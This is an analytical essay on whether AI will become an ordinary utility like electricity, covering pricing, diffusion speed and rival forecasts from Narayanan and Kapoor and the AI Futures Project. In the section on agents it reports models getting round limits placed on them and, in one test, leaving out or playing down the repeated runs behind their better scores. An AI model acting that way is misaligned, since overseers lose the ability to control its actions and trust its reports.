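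AI researchers have their own version of Weiser's idea. They complain that once a program works, people stop calling it AI, a remark often credited to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". Route planners and chess programs both began as AI research, but few people now call either one AI. People instead use the term for whatever computers have only recently become able to do. If that habit continues, people will gradually stop noticing individual uses of AI, but AI as a whole will keep attracting attention as long as it gains new abilities.

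### Processors, phones and optical fibre

In *AI models are having their iPhone moment. What's Next?* (June 2026), the technology writer Om Malik describes three technologies that went from exciting to ordinary, starting with the computer processor. For about thirty years, manufacturers competed on clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. That competition ended around 2005, with Intel's Pentium 4 at 3.8 gigahertz, because chips that had once drawn 15 to 20 watts were drawing 70 to 100 and wasting much of it as heat. Manufacturers began adding cores and improving performance per watt instead, and laptop buyers stopped asking about clock speed.

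Smartphones went through the same change faster. For a few years after the first iPhone in 2007, each new model was clearly better than the last. By about 2013 to 2015 the differences had become small, and nearly a quarter of users now keep a phone for three or four years.

Malik argues that in both cases people lost interest because improvement had slowed. This is only partly true of processors. Clock speed levelled off while chips kept improving in other ways, so it became a poor guide to performance and buyers lost interest in it.

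Malik's third case is optical fibre. In the mid-1990s, the lines that carried internet traffic across continents ran at 45 megabits per second. Engineers then learned to send dozens of colours of light down one strand of glass, each carrying its own stream of data. A single pair of fibres can now carry 51.2 terabits per second, about a million times as much, which amounts to about twenty doublings in thirty years. Few people who make a video call have heard of the method. Malik sees no sign that AI is slowing down, so he expects it to follow the same path as fibre. He predicts that by 2028 people will ask what new things a product can do, rather than which AI is inside it.

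If he is right, premise 5 could come true while the rival claim of exponential growth also holds. But public interest in fibre faded partly because there was a glut. Malik reported on fibre with excitement in the 1990s, when investors were putting large sums into optical networks. Many of them lost their money in the crash of 2001, which left far more cable in the ground than anyone needed. Fibre may also be closer to its limit than the story suggests, since one estimate Malik cites puts the capacity of a strand at a little over 600 terabits per second, about twelve times today's figure.

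A bigger difference is that more capable AI gives its users new decisions to make, whereas a faster fibre still only carries data. When an AI system becomes able to do a week's work instead of an hour's, its users have to decide which jobs to give it and how closely to check the results. Parents, employers and governments face similar decisions, and people tend to keep noticing a technology while they are still arguing about its rules.

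### Data centres on the ballot

AI showed little sign of fading from view in American politics in 2026. On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

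AI was also a newly prominent issue in the congressional midterms on the same day. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. It expects hearings and subpoenas in the new Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says AI did not seem to decide many votes outside the ballot measures and some local races.

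The votes on data centres fit Star and Ruhleder's account well. Chatbot users never see the building where the chatbot runs, but the people who live next door do. In 1929, long after electric light had become ordinary, Rudyard Kipling and other writers protested in *The Times* against plans to run pylons across the Sussex Downs. Opposition to data centres could therefore continue for decades even if Malik is right about software. Worries about jobs and children are harder to reconcile with his forecast, because they concern what AI does rather than where it runs. In 2026 public attention was moving in the opposite direction to his forecast, though it has until 2028 to come true.

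### Carr's prediction about information technology

The idea of selling intelligence by the unit grew out of an older plan to sell computing that way. McCarthy suggested in 1961 that computing might become a public utility like the telephone system, with subscribers paying only for the capacity they used. MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011) presents cloud computing, in which firms rent computers over the internet, as this idea put into practice.

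In *IT Doesn't Matter*, the business writer Nicholas Carr (2003) argued that a resource gives a firm an advantage only if it is scarce. Railways and electric power had given early users a brief lead, then became costs that every firm had to pay. He thought data storage, processing and transport had reached that stage. Executives saw information technology as a way to beat their rivals, and its share of American companies' capital spending had risen from less than 5% in 1965 to nearly 50% by the end of the 1990s.

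Bill Gates objected that information technology was far from perfect and could still improve. Carr answered that competitors would quickly copy any improvement. His argument could therefore hold even if progress continues, provided that copying is fast compared with progress. *Much ado about IT* replied that computing differed from railways and electricity because it was more versatile and still had unprecedented potential to grow and change.

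Carr was right about a good deal. Most firms now rent at least some of their computing, and owning servers no longer sets a firm apart. But Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2008 that the gap between leading and lagging firms had widened most in the industries that used the most information technology. Firms could all buy the same machines, but, like factories that adopted electric motors, they differed in how well they reorganised around them.

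Brynjolfsson, Hofmann and Jordan (2010) argued in *Cloud Computing and Electricity* that buying computing could not become as simple as buying electricity while computing was still changing so fast. No company needs a "Chief Electricity Officer", because electricity changes so slowly that outsiders can take care of it.

### Four features of a utility

Sam Altman has applied the comparison to AI. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* reports that at an infrastructure summit in Washington in March 2026, he said people would buy intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter" and use it for whatever they wanted. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* adds that he also hoped to make it "too cheap to meter", an old promise about nuclear power that he admitted hadn't quite worked.

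Electricity became a utility because it had identical units, a shared network, large fixed costs and, in most places, a regulated monopoly. Metering alone isn't enough to make something a utility.

A kilowatt-hour is the same whichever power station produced it, but AI companies charge by the token, and tokens vary widely in quality. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected prices for 318 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, and found that they ranged from one cent to $150 per million input tokens. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so a token doesn't measure a fixed amount of work.

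Buyers don't treat models with equal scores as interchangeable. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet *Tokens Aren't Fungible* quotes the same study's finding that open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%. An electricity company that charged ten times as much as its neighbour for the same current would soon lose its customers. Some buyers of closed models may be paying for reliability, security or support, which the scores don't measure, and others may not have looked for a cheaper model.

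AI has something closer to a shared network than cloud computing did. Brynjolfsson, Hofmann and Jordan pointed out that the rotary converter let different kinds of electrical systems connect in the 1890s, and that customers of several cloud companies had no equivalent. A marketplace like OpenRouter partly fills that role, because a customer can send the same prompt to a different model. But the new model may answer differently, so a careful firm has to test it before switching. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms mainly use one model, although the leading models change often.

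The fixed costs are large. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, reports that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and revenue of more than $20 billion a year. If those computers ran at full power all year, revenue would be about $1.20 per kilowatt-hour, roughly ten times what American businesses pay for electricity. Most of what customers pay for is therefore not power. But fixed costs gave electricity companies local monopolies because a second set of wires down the same street was wasteful, and the wires lasted for decades. A rival AI company can train its own model without laying new wires to customers, and a leading model can be out of date within months.

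AI is also moving away from monopoly. Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026. No regulator sets the price of a token or requires a company to serve everyone. According to Gizmodo, Friar and Altman both suggested that the government might have to back the industry's investments, then withdrew the idea. An electricity monopoly usually accepts price controls in exchange for some protection of its investments, but neither Friar nor Altman had offered to accept them.

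OpenAI's own plans don't look much like those of an electric utility, which doesn't charge a business more because its products sell well. Besides subscriptions and usage fees, Friar describes advertising and a future in which OpenAI takes a share of the value its models create, for example in drug discovery.

### Falling prices and expensive models

The price of a given level of AI performance has nonetheless fallen fast. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by their price. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. At this rate, AI would become a hundred times cheaper in two to three years, while light in Britain took the whole twentieth century to do so.

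Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. It measured the price per token, which makes the fall look larger because newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer. Its figures also covered earlier years, when prices may have been falling faster.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. Du's data seem to show something similar, with prices falling quickly for cheap models but hardly at all for flagships. However, he defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million tokens, so models drop out of the group when their price falls below $5. The comparison by Gundlach and colleagues doesn't have this flaw.

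As prices fell, customers spent much of the savings on better AI. A later version of Demirer's study, quoted in the German newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, found that the token-weighted median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found heavy use of expensive closed models alongside cheap open ones. It concludes that even drastic price differences don't shift all demand to the cheaper models.

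Part of the reason is that token prices can be a small fraction of the cost of a job. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) describes Friar's proposal that firms count the full cost of each successful task, including retries and human checking. Suppose a firm retries each task until it succeeds. A cheap model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time, while an expensive one costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time.

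| Cost of each successful task | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks the result for free | $0.14 | $1.05 |
| A person checks each attempt, at a cost of $5 | $7.29 | $6.32 |

The cheap model costs much less overall if checking its work is free, but more if a person has to read everything. OpenAI has an interest in counting the cost of checking, since its models are among the most expensive. AI is already becoming a commodity for everyday tasks. Executives told Axios that they increasingly send these tasks to the cheapest model that can do them and keep the best models for the hardest work.

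Open-weight models offer a test of Carr's argument about copying, since a model's abilities are no longer scarce once it is available to download. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen.

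That is very fast copying by the standards of railways or electric motors. Whether it is fast enough to make AI a commodity depends on how quickly the best models improve. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model four months behind has a horizon a little under half as long as the leader's. If they doubled only every two years, the same model would have nearly 90% of the leader's horizon, and few customers would pay ten times as much for the difference. Fast progress therefore delays the point at which the second half of premise 5 becomes true of the best models. But AI at any fixed level of capability can become cheap and widely available within about a year, even while the newest models remain scarce and expensive.

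### A kilowatt-hour does not act

A deeper problem with the utility comparison is that electricity does nothing until it reaches a machine that someone designed for a purpose, while AI companies increasingly sell agents that choose their own steps towards a goal. Friar expects the next agents to run continuously and "take action across tools".

An AI agent's metered bill is harder to predict than a lamp's. A 60-watt lamp left on for a month uses about 43 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than $10 in most of America, and its owner can calculate that in advance. An agent's bill depends on the number of steps it takes, which the agent determines as it runs. Axios mentions an executive whose company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's Claude in one month.

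Many companies build agents on AI models they rent, much as appliances run on mains current. The comparison is limited because an agent can behave quite differently when its owner switches to another model, while a washing machine does the same thing whichever power station supplies it. An AI supplier also has more reason to care what customers do, because a model can supply the skill for an attack, whereas electricity can only power a burglar's drill. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

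Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would reply that people can still treat agents as tools. Electricity was dangerous too, and engineers made it safe enough for homes with insulation, fuses and wiring rules. An agent's owner can limit which files it can open and how much it can spend, keep a log of its actions, and require a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. The owner can do all this without understanding how the model works inside, just as an electrician can fit a fuse without understanding the physics of electrons.

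This reply is convincing for short jobs whose results someone can check, but weaker for long ones. Agents look for ways round obstacles as part of their job, so a limit on an agent is less reliable than a fuse on a circuit. Owners also rely partly on agents' own reports, and in Epoch AI's test of original research, both models left out or played down the repeated runs that had produced their better scores. Independent checks can catch this, but they take time, and nobody has time to check every step taken by the agents that would save the most work.

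Temporary staff may be a better comparison than electricity. Agencies have sold office work by the hour for generations, so something that acts can be sold by metered use. But a firm that hires a temporary bookkeeper still asks for references, limits access to the bank account and checks the books.

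## What the history of technology implies for AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will transform the world depend on when AI becomes able to do some kind of work and how long that ability then takes to change the economy. Much of electricity's long delay in changing factories came after it could already do the work. The history of how technologies spread is better evidence about this later delay than about when AI will reach any given ability.

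A 2026 discussion at Astral Codex Ten shows how much a forecast of AI's capability can differ from a forecast of its effect on jobs. One estimate gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A commenter combined this with an estimate of how long employers would take to adopt such AI, and got a one-in-sixteen chance that AI would replace half of knowledge workers by 2030. This figure is probably too low even on its own assumptions, because it seems to leave out cases where the AI arrives in 2028 or 2029 and employers adopt it at once.

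### Speed limits between the laboratory and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case that the gap will be long. Their April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts the transformative effects of AI decades away, as a median outcome, not a certainty. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, based on the essay, divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages.

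| Stage | Example from software | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Experiments on how much it helps users | Reliability lags behind capability |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
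| Adaptation | Software made for each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and habits change slowly |

The later stages also affect the earlier ones, because developers learn from how people use their products. Self-driving cars had to improve on real roads, a few more cars at a time, because their mistakes can kill people, and that took more than two decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person within hours by playing against itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* uses this contrast to explain what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a normal technology. If most valuable work is like driving, slow diffusion will delay the first date as well as the second.

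Unreliability is one reason good test results don't translate into useful products. Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that the accuracy of leading agents had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, so someone has to check all its work.

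Software development is a hard test for the slow view, because AI is especially good at it, programmers adopted AI quickly and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for the result. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. That roughly fits Narayanan's suggestion that writing code is a third of the work, since making that third eight times as fast would raise total output by 41%, and making it instant would raise it by 50%.

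The study shows where the bottleneck was with the agents of the time, so it can't rule out that AI will eventually take over the deciding and the testing. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even if the technical obstacles disappear, societies can choose to keep people accountable through laws and professional norms. Their view is harder to test because, as they acknowledge, it is as much a recommendation as a forecast.

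In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. They say people confuse deployment with diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. But they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Narayanan still thought that the adaptation stage had "not really started yet", even in software.

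The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar forecast without examining AI in any detail. In his Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here means general-purpose technology), he counts four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose and fell together. The first three booms ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the present one to end soon. He worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993 and now thinks he was gullible about that era's hype. He expects AI to take decades to noticeably affect economic growth or the share of people in work.

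Hanson's method protects him from hype, but it would produce the same forecast for an AI that drafts emails as for one that can run a company. The four cycles are also mostly evidence about investors. Internet use, for example, kept growing every year after the crash of 2000.

### Why AI might need less reorganisation

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, when the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A doctor can consult a chatbot without waiting for the hospital's approval. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which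 only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two sides therefore disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now.

Bold users determine how quickly AI is adopted only where they can take business from cautious ones. A trading firm with better AI can do that within days, but a hospital that avoids AI will keep most of its patients for years. The AI Futures Project therefore puts most weight on a few users, namely AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know their own models well, so the usual obstacles to adoption hardly apply to them.

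Early electric motors could run machinery built for steam engines, but factory owners gained little from the switch because energy was such a small part of their costs. Narayanan points out that the motors failed as "drop-in" replacements for steam engines, and expects AI agents to fail as drop-in replacements for workers. But pay makes up more than half of national income in rich countries, so a firm that could hire an AI for a tenth of a worker's wage would save a great deal without reorganizing.

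This argument assumes an AI that can do the whole job, including the parts nobody has written down. Such a system could also help with any remaining reorganisation by redesigning procedures, writing software to connect old systems and training staff. It would find it harder to settle who is liable for a mistake or to persuade a department to agree to its own closure.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) largely concedes that AI will diffuse slowly. It judges Narayanan and Kapoor "closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it gives no reason to expect widespread adoption any sooner.

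### The forecasts, and what both camps accept

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates coding early in 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, all three authors whose forecasts appear below had later medians.

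The forecasts have since moved in both directions. The first two columns of dates, from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are for "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a system that can do virtually everything people can do and match the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. The last two columns are for an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Those dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and, for Lifland, from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

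| Forecaster | Strong AGI, median in April 2025 | Strong AGI, median in November 2025 | Automated Coder, previous median | Automated Coder, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 | | |

AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast dates slightly closer again. Lifland's median for strong AGI had moved later by four years over seven months, so a difference of a year or two means little.

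The founders of Google DeepMind give similar dates. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. As a test, he has proposed seeing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Digg reported in November 2026 that his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Both men help run a company that would profit from AGI. Their estimates concern only the first date, so they don't contradict Hanson's.

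The joint statement published by Asterisk in November 2025 narrows the dispute considerably. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that industries will hand over tasks to AI gradually until then. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, "things would not be normal at all". Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and none of them would be very surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight then.

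Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long practice in the real world, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. The other three expect AI that automates its own research to reach strong AGI much sooner. The history of electricity can't settle this, because dynamos didn't have to learn factory workers' jobs.

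### Engines and horses

People who expect a sudden change also have a historical example, the replacement of horses by engines. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) quotes an essay by the Anthropic researcher Andy Jones. Jones writes that after the steam engine was invented around 1700, engines got 20% better each decade for two centuries, and for the first 120 years horses were unaffected. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. He concludes that progress in engines was steady but "equivalence to horses was sudden".

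The figure for engines is about right. The first steam engines turned roughly 0.5% of their fuel's energy into work, and the best ones of 1900 turned nearly 20%, a 40-fold gain. Growth of 20% per decade for twenty decades gives a 38-fold gain. The figure for horses is wrong. American agricultural statistics count horses and mules on farms.

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Fall since 1915 |
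|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 | |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 28% |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 45% |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 71% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 88% |

The number of horses fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1950, and it took 45 years to fall by nearly 90%. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives a similar figure, an 85% fall from 1910 to 1960. The decline was still fast compared with two centuries of improvement, but it took about as long as electricity took to change factories.

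Jones's version also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of engine. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that canals, railways and other inventions had made horses more productive or given them new work, even when those inventions took over some of the horses' old tasks. Horse employment collapsed with the arrival of vehicles powered by internal combustion, which could replace horses in almost everything. In 1915, when the number of farm horses and mules was near its peak, a booklet advertising tractors still said that some horses "will always have to be kept".

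The mechanism Jones describes is sound, however. Suppose an engine costs 6.2 times as much as a horse for the same work, and engines do 20% more work per dollar each decade. After 50 years the engine costs 2.5 times as much, after 90 years it costs 1.2 times as much, and nobody has bought one. The costs are equal in year 100, and ten years later the engine is 17% cheaper and nobody buys a horse. *step changes from steady progress* warns that people used to a long period without adoption will expect the switch to be just as slow.

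In practice the change is less abrupt, because engines become worth buying for some jobs before others. If the cost at which a buyer would switch is $F$ times as high in the easiest job as in the hardest, and the engine's cost falls at a continuous rate $g$ a year, the whole replacement takes

$$T = \frac{\ln F}{g}$$

The table shows how long this is for different values of $F$ and different rates of improvement.

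| Spread between jobs ($F$) | 20% better each decade | Cost halves each decade | Cost falls fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22 years | 6 years | 3 months |
| 4 | 76 years | 20 years | 10 months |
| 100 | 253 years | 66 years | 2.9 years |

If tractors had improved by 20% a decade, as steam engines did, horses could have disappeared within 45 years only if the jobs they did were very similar. Tractors probably improved faster than that. The Farmall of 1924 could cultivate between rows of growing crops, which most earlier tractors could not, and rubber tyres followed in the 1930s.

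Gundlach and colleagues found two rates at which the cost of a fixed level of AI performance is falling, and the right-hand column uses the slower one. If price were all that mattered, within about three years AI could go from its easiest jobs to ones a hundred times harder to do cheaply. Jones saw something similar on a small scale. His chart of technical questions at Anthropic shows AI answers rising sharply from October 2024 and overtaking human answers within months. But a new employee who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague doesn't have to reorganise anything, whereas a farmer who bought a tractor had to find the money, replace the implements and learn to repair the machine.

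Workers also differ from horses in that they can retrain, own shares in the machines and vote, whereas owners stopped breeding horses once the animals earned less than they cost to keep. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the early 1980s that workers might be replaced as horses were. As *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes, unemployment has mostly stayed far below its 1982 peak since then, and most economists now scoff at the comparison. Employment has held up so far, but demand for horses also held up until a general substitute arrived.

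### How much three cases can tell us

The statistical basis for expecting a long gap is thin. It rests on three cases, with waits of about 60 years for steam, 36 for electricity and 25 for computers. If AI's wait comes from the same distribution as those three, with no trend, each of the four is equally likely to be the shortest or the longest. AI then has a one-in-four chance of a wait under 25 years and the same chance of one over 60. The forecast also depends on the start date, since a 25-year wait would end in 2047 if counted from the launch of ChatGPT, but in 2037 if counted from the breakthrough in image recognition that began the deep-learning boom.

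Historians also chose these cases knowing how they turned out. The list of general-purpose technologies leaves out promising inventions that failed, such as the airship, so it overstates the chance that a promising invention will transform the economy. It may also exaggerate the delay, since economists studied electricity so closely because its gains came late. *AI is Not Normal Technology* proposes social media, search engines and the smartphone as closer comparisons, all of which became popular within years. They are better guides to how quickly people adopt AI than to how quickly it raises output, since none of them produced a productivity surge like that of the 1920s.

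The economist Paul Krugman accepts electrification as a good comparison because it helped economists predict the delayed benefits of computers. But he would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without any radical new technology, and to the information technology boom, which ended disappointingly early. Across these episodes, a long wait followed by a large surge is only one of several patterns.

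Electricity is a good reference case for AI where firms have to redesign work around a tool that does part of it. It becomes a worse one as AI gets better at doing the rest of the work, because electric motors couldn't help plan a factory. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that history has no suitable reference case, because earlier inventions complemented human thought while AI imitates it. If so, history can't support a forecast of rapid change either, and forecasters should be less certain about the timing rather than expect change sooner.

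### How the predictions for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Kokotajlo, who has a longer forecasting record than most, wrote an essay in 2021 called *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor found its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but thought its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and they report that he conceded this. One forecaster's record proves little, but it suggests that the date when AI reaches a capability is easier to predict than the date when that capability changes society.

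*AI 2027* has predicted the pace of AI research well. In its scenario, AI speeds up progress in methods by 50% in early 2026 and threefold in January 2027. Cotra inferred from METR's work at Anthropic that methods there were improving two to three times as fast by October 2026, which is close to the scenario's schedule. Governments moved faster than the scenario. The AI Futures Project notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with AI companies in mid-2025, which the scenario had not expected until late 2026. The scenario also has the job market for junior programmers in turmoil by the end of 2026, but the evidence of harm to young workers is still limited and disputed.

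Narayanan and Kapoor have done better on the economy. In 2025, they predicted that the world in 2027 would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". With a month to go, that looks right for most jobs and most people's working hours. Their side can also cite radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would overtake them within five years, but Narayanan reports that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and their number has grown.

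Their predictions about capability have held up less well. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against one's interests, so the prediction about persuasion has not strictly failed, but it now looks doubtful.

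In his July talk, Narayanan also said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. He had called creativity the prime example of a task that nobody can verify, but a proof is easy to verify and can still take creativity to find. His view has more support in research that lacks such a check. His team had described a test in which agents tackle questions whose answers researchers have found but not yet published. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two such cases. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

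Both camps were wrong about mathematics. In their joint statement in Asterisk, they predicted that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. It is debatable whether AI worked independently in 2026, since people still chose many of the problems it solved. But the two camps disagreed about almost everything after 2030 and still agreed on this limit, which held in mathematics for about a year.
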